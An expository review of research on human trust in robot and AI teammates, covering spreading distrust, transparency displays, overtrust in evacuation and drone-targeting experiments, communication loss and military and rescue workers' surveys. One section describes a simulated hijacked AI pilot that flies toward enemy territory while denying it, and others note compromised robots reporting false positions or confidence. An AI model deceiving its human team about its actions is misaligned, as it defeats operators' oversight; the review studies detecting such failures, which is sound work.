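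People even extend distrust to devices they know nothing about. Rice and colleagues asked 94 Americans in an online survey to imagine a flight. Some read that the oxygen masks had dropped by mistake, and the rest read the same story without the failure. Those who read about the failure gave lower ratings to the mask system and to other equipment on the aircraft, including the autopilot, landing gear and video screens. A second survey, of 120 people, used a faulty low-fuel light in a rental car instead and found the same pattern.

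In the two surveys, the failure accounted for 37% and 33% of the variation in ratings once other effects were set aside. These figures overstate how far distrust spread to the other devices, because they combine the device that failed with the four that did not. Rice and colleagues also tested which people were most likely to extend their distrust from one device to others. Age, income and familiarity with automation did not predict this. The only predictor was "feelings of negativity when automated devices fail", which accounted for about a fifth of the variation in lost trust. But that question comes close to asking people whether they lose trust when a device fails, and they answered it just after giving their trust ratings.

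### Experiments in which distrust stayed put

In the early 1990s, Lee and Moray had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant with three subsystems, each of which they could control by hand or leave to automation. One subsystem sometimes failed. Lopez and colleagues recount that people's trust in that subsystem changed, but their trust in the other two did not fall as a result.

Lopez and colleagues got a similar result with lamps. They asked 82 students to set the lights in four rooms of a simulated smart home, either with sliders or through a voice assistant. Everything worked in the first half of the experiment, but in the second half the automation for one room worked only 60% of the time. Students who had a single assistant for the whole house changed their trust ratings for every room. For students who had four assistants, each with its own name and voice, trust fell only for the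 faulty room.

However, students in both groups cut back their use of automation only in the room where it was failing. Their ratings suggested that distrust spreads when one voice speaks for the whole house, but their use of the automation did not, so an experimenter who recorded only one of these measures would have missed the disagreement between them.

Distrust stayed with the faulty part in these two experiments, but it spread among gauges and drones. Lopez and colleagues think distrust stays contained only if people see the parts as fundamentally distinct agents, and that a voice achieves this but a different coat of paint does not. Voices may help with ratings, but distrust also stayed with the faulty part in the pasteurisation plant, which had no voices. It may matter more that people in both experiments decided part by part whether to use the automation or do the job themselves,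 which gave them a reason to remember how each part had performed. The students also heard after each attempt whether the automation had succeeded, they had seen every room work perfectly before one began to fail, and very little was at stake. The experiments differ in all these ways at once, so we cannot tell from them which difference matters.

This suggests asking the firefighters to decide about each robot separately ("send robot two into the print shop, or go yourself?") instead of showing them a merged map with one colour per room. The merged map hides which robot produced a reading, so a firefighter may understandably blame both when a reading is wrong.

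### When it is reasonable to distrust the others too

After a short session with several machines, it is sensible to let the failures of some influence one's opinion of a similar machine that has made no errors. Psychologists usually treat this spread of distrust as a mistake. It is one in their experiments, because they design the other aids to be perfect, but the participants do not know that. A drone that is wrong a quarter of the time still has about a 6% chance of giving ten right answers in a row. To rule out an error rate of 5% with 95% confidence, a person would need to see about 59 right answers in a row.

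A more important reason is that machines on a real team often share parts. Suppose the fire service thinks there is a 10% chance that heat upsets the gas sensor used in both robots. If it does, each robot misses half of all leaks. If it does not, each misses 2%. Before the search, the expected miss rate is just under 7%. Then the first robot misses a leak that the firefighter finds with her own detector. The chance that heat is to blame becomes

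(0.10 × 0.5) / (0.10 × 0.5 + 0.90 × 0.02) ≈ 0.735

and the expected miss rate of the second robot becomes

0.735 × 0.5 + 0.265 × 0.02 ≈ 0.37

The firefighter should now trust the second robot much less, even though she knows of no mistake it has made. If the robots had unrelated sensors from different makers, she could infer almost nothing about the second robot from the first one's miss.

The same reasoning applies with more force when an adversary is involved. Someone who has taken control of one drone has probably tried to take over the others, and may have succeeded if they run the same software. An operator trained to judge each drone on its own record would keep relying on the others until they too did something visibly wrong. Walliser and colleagues recommend cues and training to reduce system-wide trust. That is good advice when machines fail independently, but it could be dangerous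 when they don't. Lopez and colleagues acknowledge a related exception. In a processing plant that is safe only when every subsystem works, designers may want operators to stop using all of them when one becomes unreliable.

In both cases, the operator does not know what the machines have in common. If the tablet displayed a line such as "both robots use the same gas sensor", she would know before anything failed whether to extend her distrust of one robot to the other.

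### What information does to trust

In 2014, Jessie Chen and colleagues published a widely used model of transparency, or how much a machine should reveal. In Kalluri's summary, the model has three levels. The first shows the machine's current state, the second its reasoning and the third the outcomes it predicts. On the firefighter's tablet, the first level might show that robot two is in the corridor and heading for the print shop. The second would add that it chose the print shop because readings rise towards that door. The third would add that it should finish in four minutes and may lose radio contact on the way. Citing earlier research, Kalluri reports that more transparency generally improves calibration, but that too much information adds to the operator's mental load.

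A display could raise trust without improving calibration, so it matters how experimenters measure its effect. An operator can err by rejecting good advice or by accepting bad advice. Suppose a program gives 100 recommendations, 80 of them right, and the operator accepts 70% regardless of quality. A new display makes the program more persuasive, and she now accepts 90%, still regardless of quality.

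| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Correct decisions out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 right, old display | 56 | 6 | 62 |
| 80 right, new display | 72 | 2 | 74 |
| 20 right, old display | 14 | 24 | 38 |
| 20 right, new display | 18 | 8 | 26 |

In ordinary conditions, the new display raises her correct decisions from 62 to 74, but she catches only two of the 20 errors, down from six. If an adversary then corrupts the program so that only 20 recommendations are right, she makes worse decisions with the new display than with the old one. Reporting only overall accuracy, or only trust, would hide this. A user should ask for separate figures on how often people accept correct recommendations and how often they catch wrong ones.

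Experiments on transparency often provide trust ratings. McKenna and colleagues include one by Sanders and others (2014), in which 73 people shared control of a drone during a simulated emergency evacuation. The drone gave minimal, contextual or constant information. Compared with minimal information, constant information raised trust by about 0.39 standard deviations and contextual information by about 0.18. These figures are approximate because McKenna and colleagues had to estimate the size of each group.

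Telling people how each of several machines is performing has helped less than one might expect. In *Applying the Reliance-Compliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task*, Geels, Rice and colleagues (2011) gave people information and feedback about four aids, each either 70% or 100% reliable. Overall performance improved, but the rates at which people agreed with the aids showed that they still largely treated the four as one. Walliser and colleagues found a result between treating the machines as one and judging each separately. Lopez and colleagues reported that feedback on each drone stopped people from trusting all four equally, but the faulty drone still lowered trust in the others.

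Perhaps they were right to be wary of the other three drones. A score for past performance shows that those drones have made no mistakes so far, but not whether they could develop the same fault as the fourth. Feedback on performance supports only one of the three bases of trust that Lee and See distinguished. A brief explanation of why the fourth drone was failing, such as a damaged lens, would support another, process, and might do more to limit people's distrust to that drone.

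Displaying a machine's confidence also helps an operator only if the machine is right more often when the figure is high. Software can compute high confidence from a sensor that solvent fumes have already overwhelmed, and an adversary who controls a robot can make it show any figure. Confidence figures are therefore most useful against ordinary hazards that the machine's designers anticipated, and an operator facing an adversary still needs an independent check.

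### What people say and what they do

The evidence on trust in robots comes largely from questionnaires. Hancock and colleagues found that researchers had measured trust almost exclusively by asking people once, after a single interaction. Practice had improved somewhat by the time of McKenna's analysis. Of the 21 studies, nine used only questions, three used only observed behaviour, and nine used both.

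In a well-known questionnaire by Jian, Bisantz and Drury (2000), people rate 12 statements from 1 to 7. Some are about performance ("The system is reliable") and others are about suspicion ("The system is deceptive", "The system behaves in an underhanded manner"). The statements about suspicion could pick up worries about a compromised machine, which a question about accuracy would not. Lopez and colleagues asked about accuracy, explaining trust as believing in the accuracy of the automation.

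But Jian's statements all refer to "the system". A firefighter working with two robots and a tablet program has to decide whether that means one robot, the program or all of them together, and two firefighters may decide differently. A researcher who wants to know whether distrust has spread needs to ask about each member by name and then about the team. Even then the answers can mislead, because people define the terms in trust questionnaires differently and find some questions ambiguous, as Chita-Tegmark and others found in research that Webb and Hunt cite.

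Measuring trust by behaviour avoids some of these problems but introduces others. Experimenters have counted how often people use an aid, agree with it, check its work or override it. Each count depends on what else the person could do, as in the Bristol experiment. In the smart home, almost nobody overrode the automation, so counting overrides could not have revealed a loss of trust. Webb and Hunt suggest eye movements as another sign of trust, since gaze and pupil size have tracked it in some research. Such measures require people to wear equipment that an improvised team is unlikely to have.

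To predict how people will rely on a team, a user should therefore give more weight to whether participants agreed with, checked or used the machines than to how they rated them, provided that participants had a real alternative. By this standard, the experiments on gauges and drones are better evidence that distrust spreads from one machine to another than the online surveys are, because they recorded what people did when an aid that was always right gave them advice.

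### How far the results carry

Lee and See's definition of trust requires that the person could be harmed. For the students in the smart home, whose average age was 19, the worst outcome was a badly lit dining room. Keller and Rice's participants all came from one university. Rice's survey respondents only had to imagine a failure, and they learned at once that there was no emergency. Among McKenna's 21 studies, those with a large, heavy robot nearby came closest to physical risk. Their average effect was 0.13, but this estimate was so uncertain that the true effect could easily be zero.

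The machines in these experiments were also unusually unreliable. Lopez and colleagues cite estimates that trust drops noticeably once reliability falls to between 60% and 70%, and the faulty aids were mostly in or near that range. A robot that an emergency service had bought and tested would probably fail much less often. People might not notice such a robot's errors for weeks, and distrust may spread differently after a single rare but serious failure than when one aid is wrong three times in ten. The experiments were also too short to show whether people who have worked with the same four drones for months learn to tell them apart.

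*Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles* (Brewer, Baker and colleagues, 2022) gives some idea of what changes with realistic equipment. It covers crews from one US Army platoon during live-fire exercises at Fort Carson, Colorado. Each robotic vehicle had an operator, who controlled its movement, and a gunner. Three of the four crews scored at least 600 points out of 700, but operators rated the vehicles' trustworthiness at only 1.6 on average on a scale from 1 to 7, and gunners rated it at 3.5. The soldiers chose to do many tasks by hand, so their good scores are weak evidence that they could rely on the autonomy. They attributed their caution to safety, reliability and the newness of the equipment, which was still under development.

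The gunners also gave low ratings to the vehicle's ability to drive itself (2.0 on average), although they had not used that function. Brewer and colleagues suggest that the operators' opinions had influenced them. The evidence is tentative, because there were only eight operators and gunners, and the gunners may have seen the vehicle go wrong themselves. But it fits what Guo and colleagues found when pairs of people told each other their ratings of drones. Experiments with one student at a screen cannot capture this influence between teammates.

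## Experiments under danger, lost communications and attack

Researchers cannot test trust in a real building fire, so they fill a corridor with artificial smoke to see whether people will follow a robot out, or ask people to imagine that a wrong answer will kill somebody. The results seem to conflict. In some experiments people follow machines they have good reason to doubt, while in others they lose trust in a robot because it goes silent for three minutes.

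### Following a robot through smoke

In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016), volunteers followed a robot to a meeting room, which showed them how well it found its way. For half of the 26 people in the main experiment, a hidden researcher first steered the robot into the wrong room and round in circles. Later, smoke filled the corridor and an alarm went off. When the volunteers came out, the robot was pointing towards an exit they had never used. They could have gone back through the smoke to the door they had come in by, but all 26 went the way it pointed.

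In smaller follow-up tests, the robot performed worse. During the emergency itself, it pointed some volunteers to a dark room with no visible exit. Most of them still did not leave the way they had come in.

All 13 people in the main experiment who had watched the robot get lost still followed it. The sample is small, but chance is a poor explanation for the result. If four in five people would follow such a robot, all 13 would do so about one time in twenty.

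Why the volunteers followed the robot is less clear. According to Georgia Tech, where the experiment took place, the researchers thought the robot might have become an authority figure under the pressure of the emergency. In their earlier simulations without a realistic emergency, people did not trust a robot that had made mistakes. Wagner (2024), in *Understanding Human-Robot Trust During Emergencies*, suggests that fight-or-flight instincts may influence people's decisions under duress. The robot also had the words "Emergency Guide Robot" on its side. In Lee and See's terms, the volunteers may have given more weight to its purpose than to its performance. Getting lost on the way to a meeting is also not strong evidence that a robot doesn't know the fire exits.

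The participants may also have trusted the university more than the robot. One participant in the Bristol search experiment told Milivojevic and colleagues that the organisers would not have brought people in if they thought the robot might fail: "You must have had faith in that machine". A volunteer who reasons like this may follow a robot through fake smoke but refuse to follow one in a real fire. However, hotel guests might reason the same way about a robot that the hotel had installed.

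The evidence since then is mixed. Wagner still reports that people tend to over-trust robots in emergencies, but he co-authored the 2016 study, so this is not an independent check. Milivojevic and colleagues cite earlier findings that people trust robots less after poor performance in urgent, high-risk situations. The 2016 researchers had wanted to know whether people would trust rescue robots at all. After the experiment, Wagner suggested in the World Economic Forum's *Would you trust a robot to save your life?* (2016) that a more important question might be how to prevent too much trust. Robinette added, "We don't know why people trust or don't trust machines."

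### Deciding whether to kill on a robot's advice

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, had people play the operator of an armed drone. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight pictures for about two thirds of a second each, four marked with an enemy symbol and four with a civilian symbol. One picture then reappeared without its symbol. Participants said which symbol it had carried, heard a robot's opinion, answered again, and decided whether to fire a missile. The instructions reminded them that mistakes could kill children.

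The robot told participants that it could be wrong. In fact, its opinions were random, and it disagreed with the participant in half of the rounds, regardless of who was right. Participants did not learn during the task which answers were correct.

| | Laboratory, 135 people | Online, 423 people |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers that were right after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
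| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Changed the decision about firing when it disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Kept their answer when the robot agreed | 98.8% | 97.8% |

Participants were selective about when they deferred to the robot. They were more likely to change a wrong answer than a correct one, and less likely to change "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse. They were also more likely to keep an answer when they felt sure of it. In the laboratory, people who kept their answer against the robot's advice had rated their confidence at 66 out of 100 on average, compared with 49 for those who changed it.

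The robot's agreement also did harm. More than a quarter of first answers were wrong, and participants almost always kept a wrong answer when the robot agreed with it. People who kept their answers after the robot agreed also became about 16 points more confident, even though its opinions were random.

Switching was reasonable given what participants believed. If two observers make independent errors and disagree about a yes-or-no question, the better observer is more likely to be right. In the online experiment, people rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9. Their mistake was in these ratings, which they had almost no evidence for.

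They did have one clue. Suppose a person is right 72% of the time and the robot 80% of the time, with independent errors. They will disagree when exactly one of them is wrong:

0.72 × 0.20 + 0.28 × 0.80 ≈ 0.37

A robot that is guessing will disagree with the person half of the time, so a person who knows that she does better than chance could detect a useless adviser by how often it disagrees with her. But over 12 rounds, a guessing robot would disagree about six times and a useful one four or five times, a difference nobody would notice. Telling the two apart with reasonable confidence would take about 90 rounds. A tablet program could count the disagreements for a firefighter, but an adversary who knew about it could have the robot agree on unimportant rooms and lie about the one that mattered.

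Making the robot less human-like hardly reduced its influence. In the laboratory, a life-size humanoid in the room swayed people no more than the same robot on a screen. Online, people gave way to a talking humanoid in 68% of disagreements, to a talking machine with a camera in 69%, and to a machine that only showed its verdict in a text box in 65%. A plain program on a tablet could apparently have nearly the same influence.

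Holbrook and colleagues say that their task does not resemble real military targeting and was not particularly stressful. They recommend repeating it with soldiers, police and emergency medical staff. They also suggest making people deliberate before they receive advice, or giving it only on request, since such measures reduced over-trust in an experiment on planning healthy meals. Committing to an answer first is probably not enough on its own, because Holbrook's participants did that in every round.

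### When the robots stop answering

Half of the 22 participants could not get an answer from the Bristol rovers for three minutes, although the rovers never gave bad advice. Afterwards those participants rated their trust at 60.5% on average, against 81.1% for the others. The interrupted group had started at 73.3%, and a drop of that size could be chance in a group of eleven (p = 0.22). Part of the gap between the groups came from an increase in the other group's trust.

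Losing contact with the robots changed some of what participants did. Those in the interrupted group each sent the robots about 35 messages, compared with 12 in the other group. They also did about one more inspection alone and took just over two minutes longer to finish. When a robot didn't answer, their most common first response was to try the other one. That is sensible if robots fail separately, but here one interruption had cut off both.

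The tablet had warned once of a possible communications problem, but participants also had other explanations for why robots did not come. Some thought the robots were rude or selfish, and others assumed they were busy with something more important. One participant said, "If that was a real gas leak, I'd be dead." Participants were especially frustrated when a nearby robot did not come. They may have lost trust in the radio link more than in the robots, but the questionnaire could not separate the two. The difference matters to a fire service because improving the robots will not fix a faulty radio link.

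In *Co-Movement and Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams*, Webb, Milivojevic and colleagues (2024) looked for signs of lost trust in the way people moved. Ultrasound beacons on the participants' hard hats and on the robots recorded their positions. Whenever a robot was within two metres of a person, the researchers compared their changes of speed using cross-approximate entropy, which is low when the two follow similar patterns. They compared the results from before and after the interruption.

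In the interrupted group, people who fell further out of step with the blue robot also reported a greater loss of trust (r = −0.65, p = 0.04). The correlation for the red robot was weaker and could be due to chance (r = −0.42, p = 0.23), and the group without an interruption showed no significant correlation for either robot. Each of these four tests included only about ten people. If no real relationship existed and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one result with p < 0.05 would be about 19%.

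Webb and colleagues hope that falling out of step could be an early sign of damaged trust. They acknowledge that a person who has worked alone for three minutes may be out of step only because they need time to find the rhythm again. The questionnaire covered the robots in general, so a loss of trust in the blue robot alone would affect the answers only slightly.

The robots' locations also influenced which one people called. Fourteen of the 22 participants said they had mainly called whichever was nearest. This was usually the blue one, because the demonstration had led people to start anticlockwise and the blue robot went the same way. After a few minutes' work, people's opinions of each robot depended more on its route than on its abilities. Several came to see the blue robot as dependable or as "part of the team", and one thought it moved at half the speed of the red robot, though the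 two had identical hardware.

### A hijacked teammate

A series of experiments at Arizona State University with a simulated remotely piloted aircraft has included cyberattacks on machine teammates. In *Understanding the Role of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming*, McNeese, Demir and colleagues (2019) studied 22 teams, each with two human participants. A navigator planned the route and a photographer took pictures of targets. Both exchanged text messages with a pilot they believed was synthetic but who was really a trained experimenter using a restricted vocabulary. Each team flew ten missions of up to 40 minutes over two sessions, a week or two apart.

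The researchers introduced three kinds of trouble. In an automation failure, part of a display failed, and the team had 400 seconds to get the missing information from one another and take a good photograph. In an autonomy failure, the pilot misbehaved, for example by asking the same question repeatedly or leaving a target before the photographer had finished. In a cyberattack, the hijacked pilot flew towards enemy territory while denying that it was going there. To overcome the attack, a team member had to notice the aircraft's route and report it so that the mission could end.

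Teams overcame 65% of the automation failures and 64% of the autonomy failures, but only nine of the 22 teams (41%) overcame the attack. The other 13 missed it even though the navigators had learned in training which waypoint to avoid and what to do if the aircraft headed there. But the attack came only once, without rehearsal, in the last ten minutes of the last and busiest mission. Tired people might also have missed an accidental navigation error at that point, so these figures do not measure how much harder an attack is to detect than an ordinary fault.

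It is plausibly harder because a blank display or a missed photograph interrupts the work, so people notice it, while the hijacked pilot kept flying and answering messages. To detect the hijacking, someone had to compare the pilot's messages with the aircraft's actual position. The firefighter at the entrance would face the same task if a compromised robot reported that it was in the print shop while it was in the corridor. She would need a source for the robot's position other than the robot itself.

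Researchers know less about what distinguished the teams that caught the attack. The attack happened only once, so *An Empirical Exploration of Resilience in Human-Autonomy Teams* leaves it out and analyses the other two kinds of failure. *Communication Strategies in Human-Autonomy Teams During Technological Failures* also leaves it out when analysing the messages that the 22 teams exchanged. In the best teams, members volunteered information about 1.2 times a minute in normal flight, 1.6 times during automation failures and 2.0 times during autonomy failures. In the weakest teams, the rates were 0.9, 1.4 and 1.5. The best teams also asked more questions as the failures became harder to handle, but strong and weak teams did not differ in the total number of messages they sent.

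This is partly circular, because the researchers had ranked the teams in part by how many failures they overcame, and overcoming a failure required passing on information. The only evidence on the attack itself is a comparison of two teams. All three members of the team that caught the attack had communicated often during every kind of failure. In the other team, the photographer seems not to have realised that anything was wrong.

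*Team cognition in remote maritime operations*, a review that draws on aircraft studies of this kind, concludes that teams with a machine member coordinate less well than all-human teams when something unexpected happens, and find it harder to reorganise. It attributes this partly to machines' failure to anticipate what their teammates need. Some of that may be out of date, since current language models converse far more freely than the scripted pilot, though a more fluent pilot could also be more convincing when it denies where it is going.

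Trust in the pilot fell from 4.1 out of 5 after the first session to 3.5 after the second. McNeese and colleagues suggest that bad experiences from the first session carried over. But participants filled in the second questionnaire just after the mission with the attack, so the attack may explain much of the fall. The weakest teams also reported less trust among their human members, though it is unclear from the experiment whether low trust caused poor performance or the reverse.

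The participants were already suspicious. They agreed strongly (4.2 out of 5) that they wanted a good way to monitor the pilot, and less strongly (3.3) that they wanted one for their human teammate. Most teams still missed the hijacking, probably because they had other work to do and no easy way to check on the machine.

### Repairing trust after a failure

When communications with the Bristol robots returned, some participants were willing to trust them, but not fully. One praised the system for announcing that communications were back but complained that it should have explained the problem sooner. Another would return only to "half trust", having learned that a robot could cut out for a long time. Their partial trust was well calibrated, because nobody had told them what caused the outage or given them any reason to think it would not happen again.

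Webb and Hunt summarise a review of what robots can say to repair trust. Apologies work better when made soon after the failure. Explanations work less well when the failure was severe, and promises have inconsistent effects. No method has proved clearly better than the rest.

Repairing trust helps the user only if the robot merits that trust. An apology from a robot with a damaged antenna doesn't fix the antenna. If the robot instead reports that it lost radio contact behind the lift shaft and will lose it there again, the firefighter's trust may not rise, but the firefighter will know where not to send the robot.

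Leaving trust damaged can also harm the team. *Exploring the effect of automation failure on the human’s trustworthiness* points out that people who lose trust in a machine may cooperate less with it, which makes them less dependable teammates. For example, if the firefighter stops opening doors for a robot she no longer trusts, the robot's half of the building goes unsearched.

Another experiment with the aircraft simulator compared two ways of preparing people for failures. Thirty teams received training in coordination, training that stressed the pilot's shortcomings, or ordinary training. The teams that had learned about the shortcomings trusted the pilot more steadily through later failures, but performed no better than those with ordinary training. The teams trained in coordination photographed targets faster and overcame more of the pilot's failures. A fire service with one afternoon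 for training should probably spend most of it practising who passes what information to whom, and when.

### Delegating to a medic who may be a machine

In October 2025, Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) tested whether military medics would hand over decisions entirely to an AI. The trial used methods from In the Moment, a US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) programme on whether people delegate more readily to an AI that shares their priorities.

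According to Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, the medics first worked through mass-casualty scenarios on a desktop computer and in virtual reality. The scenarios had no correct answer. A medic might have to choose between an injured attacker and the victim, or decide whether to favour someone from a similar military background. The researchers used each medic's choices to build a profile of priorities. The medic then reviewed the decisions of another "medic", which was an AI with similar or different priorities, and said whether they would trust that person enough to delegate. The medics learned only after the exercise that the other "medic" was an AI.

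Hiding this lets the researchers measure the effect of shared priorities separately from people's opinions about AI. But medics in the field would presumably know they were delegating to a machine, and they may react differently. In the field study *Robots in the moral loop*, people received advice on military dilemmas from either a robot or a human. Those advised by the robot often questioned its moral authority, even when they agreed with its advice. "I do not trust the morals of a computer," one wrote. None of them mentioned following it blindly.

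The two studies asked people for different things, which may explain why this finding seems to contradict the drone experiment. Holbrook's participants were trying to recall a picture, and they thought a machine would be better at that. The advice in the field study was about right and wrong, and people saw no reason to think a machine would be a better judge of that. On this point the field study also relies on people's own explanations, and people swayed by a robot may not know it or may not want to admit it.

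Dstl's announcement describes the method but gives no results. Even if the results clearly showed that medics prefer to delegate to an AI that shares their priorities, those priorities could be unfair. A medic who favours casualties from their own regiment, for example, might be happiest to delegate to an AI that does the same. Medics would also need separate evidence that the AI can tell which casualty is bleeding to death.

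### Why people trust too much in some experiments and too little in others

| Experiment | When the machine failed | Could people see it? | Alternative to relying on it | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evacuation | Before the emergency | Yes | A known door, through smoke | All 26 followed the robot |
| Drone targets | Throughout | No | Their own uncertain memory | Changed 58% to 67% of disputed answers |
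| Bristol search | During the task | Yes | None for joint inspections | Reported lower trust, kept calling the robots |
| Hijacked aircraft | At the very end | Only by checking the route | Reporting it and ending the mission | 9 of 22 teams reported it |

The findings conflict partly because the evidence of too much trust comes from what people did, while the evidence of lost trust comes mainly from questionnaires. The Bristol participants reported less trust but still did nearly as many joint inspections. If Robinette and colleagues had relied on a questionnaire about the robot that got lost, they might also have reported a loss of trust.

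The timing of a robot's errors also explains a little about trust, though it can matter only if people notice the errors. According to Georgia Tech, the evacuation volunteers questioned the robot's directions only when it made obvious mistakes during the emergency, which suggests that people discount errors from calmer moments. But this evidence comes from only a handful of people, and the drone robot kept its influence even though it gave bad advice in every round, just as people were deciding.

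Whether people could notice the problem explains the drone and aircraft results. People could not tell that the drone robot was guessing, and someone could detect the hijacked pilot only by watching the route. Noticing the problem does not explain the evacuation result, because half of the volunteers had watched the robot get lost and followed it anyway.

The evidence is strongest that reliance depends on people's alternatives to the machine, because part of that evidence comes from within a single experiment. In the drone task, people who were surer of their own memory resisted the robot more. In the evacuation, the other way out led through smoke, and in Bristol the rules required a robot for half of the inspection points. In all three cases, people relied on a machine when they had little confidence in doing without it, whatever they thought of the machine.

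None of the experiments varied timing, visibility and alternatives separately, so this remains an interpretation. It could be tested fairly easily in the Bristol set-up by giving half of the participants a hand-held detector and telling half of each group, just before a decision, that a robot's last reading was wrong. If it is right, the warning alone will have little effect on participants' decisions. A firefighter who learns at the print-shop door that the robot has a bad sensor can act on that only if she has her own detector or permission to leave the room unsearched.

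## What soldiers, commanders and rescue workers say they need

Surveys and interviews give intended users more freedom than experiments do to say which machines they would refuse and what they would want to know before relying on one. In an experiment, the experimenter decides which machines participants encounter and what other options they have. Most military respondents so far have been officers or officer cadets, and the studies of rescue workers are small.

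### Who would refuse to work with a robot

In early 2019, more than 800 officer cadets and midshipmen at the Australian Defence Force Academy said how willing they would be to deploy in a team "involving robots to achieve a combat mission". *Risks and Benefits of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Galliott and Wyatt, 2020) reports their answers for four kinds of robot. Only 3.3% were unwilling or somewhat unwilling to deploy with a robot fully controlled by a human operator, and 6% with one that could perform some preprogrammed functions itself. Only 51.7% were willing or somewhat willing to deploy with a robot that could make preprogrammed decisions about using force within set areas. When the robot could use force independently, 48.2% of those in the army, 50% in the air force and 41.9% in the navy were unwilling or somewhat unwilling.

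In Galliott and Wyatt's figures, about 47% of respondents across the three services would not deploy alongside a fully autonomous weapon. This doesn't support their conclusion that a "significant majority" would not. But only 13.2% were fully willing, and everyone else had reservations or was unsure.

Even a large minority matters because these cadets will soon command small units. Galliott and Wyatt argue that if a lieutenant is unwilling to deploy with an armed robot, the soldiers are unlikely to trust it either, and the unit may leave it behind. An army would benefit from finding out whether its lieutenants are willing before it buys the robots.

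### What officers and cadets rank highest

The Australian cadets also rated how important each of 13 risks was to their willingness to deploy.

| Risk | Cadets who called it important |
|---|---|
| Inaccurate targeting and identification | 86% |
| Safety | 83% |
| Loss of human control | 75.5% |
| Unclear accountability | 59.4% |
| Weaker command authority | 53.8% |
| Harm to unit cohesion | 45.4% |

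A cadet could call every risk important, so the ratings don't show what anyone would give up to avoid one. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) used a method that can show these trade-offs. In October 2023, nearly 100 senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges each read nine descriptions of an AI-enabled technology in a large war. Each description combined nine features at random, and the officers rated their trust in the technology described on a five-point scale. Because the combinations were random, Lushenko could estimate each feature's effect on trust separately. The trust ratings below are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so one step on the original scale equals 0.25.

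| Change in the description | Change in trust |
|---|---|
| Civilian deaths rise from 0–2 to the highest number offered | −0.31 |
| Precision rises from moderate to maximum | +0.11 |
| International regulation replaces no regulation | +0.09 |
| Full autonomy replaces shared control | −0.09 |
| Intelligence collection replaces strikes | +0.07 |
| Contribution to the mission rises from medium to high | +0.05 |

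Civilian deaths had the largest effect partly because the descriptions covered a wide range of them. A narrower range would probably have had a smaller effect. The officers also trusted shared control more than full autonomy or fully manual operation, which suggests that they want to be able to overrule a machine without having to operate it themselves.

The two groups largely agree that accuracy and harm to their own side or to civilians matter most, followed closely by human control. Accountability matters to most of them, but less. Neither table shows how much they want a machine to give reasons, which was not one of Lushenko's nine features.

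### What rescue workers want to know

*First Responders' Perceptions of Semantic Information for Situational Awareness* (Ruan, Betta and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 22 firefighters, medics, commanders and other responders in eight countries. "Semantic information" here means labels that give sensor data meaning, such as identifying a warm shape as a casualty or an abandoned car as blocking an ambulance. The responders rated its usefulness for understanding a situation at 3.6 out of 5 on average.

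When asked for the three most important kinds of information, the responders named the type and extent of the event, hazardous materials, where people and obstacles were, which paths were usable and what medical help was nearby. Ruan and colleagues did not rank these answers. The responders also listed what stops them from getting this information, including unstable links to sensors, broken sensors, false reports and places that suddenly become dangerous. To deal with these problems, a firefighter would need to know the robot's status as well as the state of the building.

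Twenty of the responders said how accurate the labels would need to be. On average, they wanted 74.6% accuracy to trust the labels and 67.8% to find them useful. These figures are a poor guide for a designer, because a program can be highly accurate and still make the errors that matter most. If one room in ten contains a casualty, a program that marks every room empty is 90% accurate but misses every casualty. One of the other two responders gave a better answer, saying that any accuracy would do if the team knew how reliable the information was.

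In the questionnaire, 11 responders wanted to receive such information through vibration, but only four currently did. By comparison, 20 received it visually and 21 wanted to. Vibration makes sense for people who work in smoke with their hands full, but designers may have missed this need, and most prototypes, like the tablet in the office building, rely on a screen.

Users may also want to know in advance what a machine will do. *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021) gives the example of a soldier driving in a convoy of partly driverless trucks, who needs to know how the system will react to an obstacle. It suggests letting the driver ask the system "what if" questions. The example is the paper's own, not a soldier's request. The paper also found that few US military research programmes on AI and autonomy studied trust in human-machine teams directly.

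### Taking over, and cleaning up after a failure

Experienced robot operators describe problems that are harder to anticipate from a questionnaire. *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (2022) reports interviews with operators of search and rescue robots after missions with and without human help. One operator recalled times when the team lacked confidence in the software, took manual control and made the robots roll over, damaging them. Operators came to trust the autonomy more after watching the robots complete similar courses alone. One suggested that new operators start by watching too.

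These operators could take over from the robot, but they also needed to know when it would do better without them. This is hard to learn from a specification, and operators who intervene whenever they are in doubt never find out what the robot would have done.

Soldiers' stories about bomb disposal robots show how much trust depends on the way a machine fails. IEEE Spectrum's *Will Human Soldiers Ever Trust Their Robot Comrades?* describes a funeral in Iraq, with a 21-gun salute, for a remote-controlled robot called Boomer. It also quotes a Marine whose team's robot drove itself into ditches next to suspected bombs two or three times a week, and each time the team had to call bomb disposal specialists. Eventually the Marines deliberately drove it over a bomb.

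These are anecdotes, and people tell the memorable ones. Still, a reliability figure for the second robot would have left out the Marines' main complaint, that it broke down in places where someone had to go and deal with it. Before sending a robot into the basement, a fire commander might reasonably ask who will have to fetch it if it breaks down.

### What rank and experience change

In November 2023, Lushenko repeated the survey of senior officers with nearly 500 cadets in the US Reserve Officers' Training Corps (*Trust but verify*, 2024). The cadets trusted the technologies more than the senior officers did and were more willing to work with less accurate ones, particularly when these contributed most to the mission. Differing standards for the same machine could cause friction between a team's commander and its junior officers. The groups differ in age, rank and experience, so the comparison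 doesn't show which of these accounts for the results.

Ruan's more senior responders usually knew more about an incident beforehand than operators did. Ruan and colleagues suggest that leaders need a more abstract picture because they must consider the whole mission, while junior responders handle narrower tasks. This is only a plausible guess, because the sample was 22 people spread over several roles.

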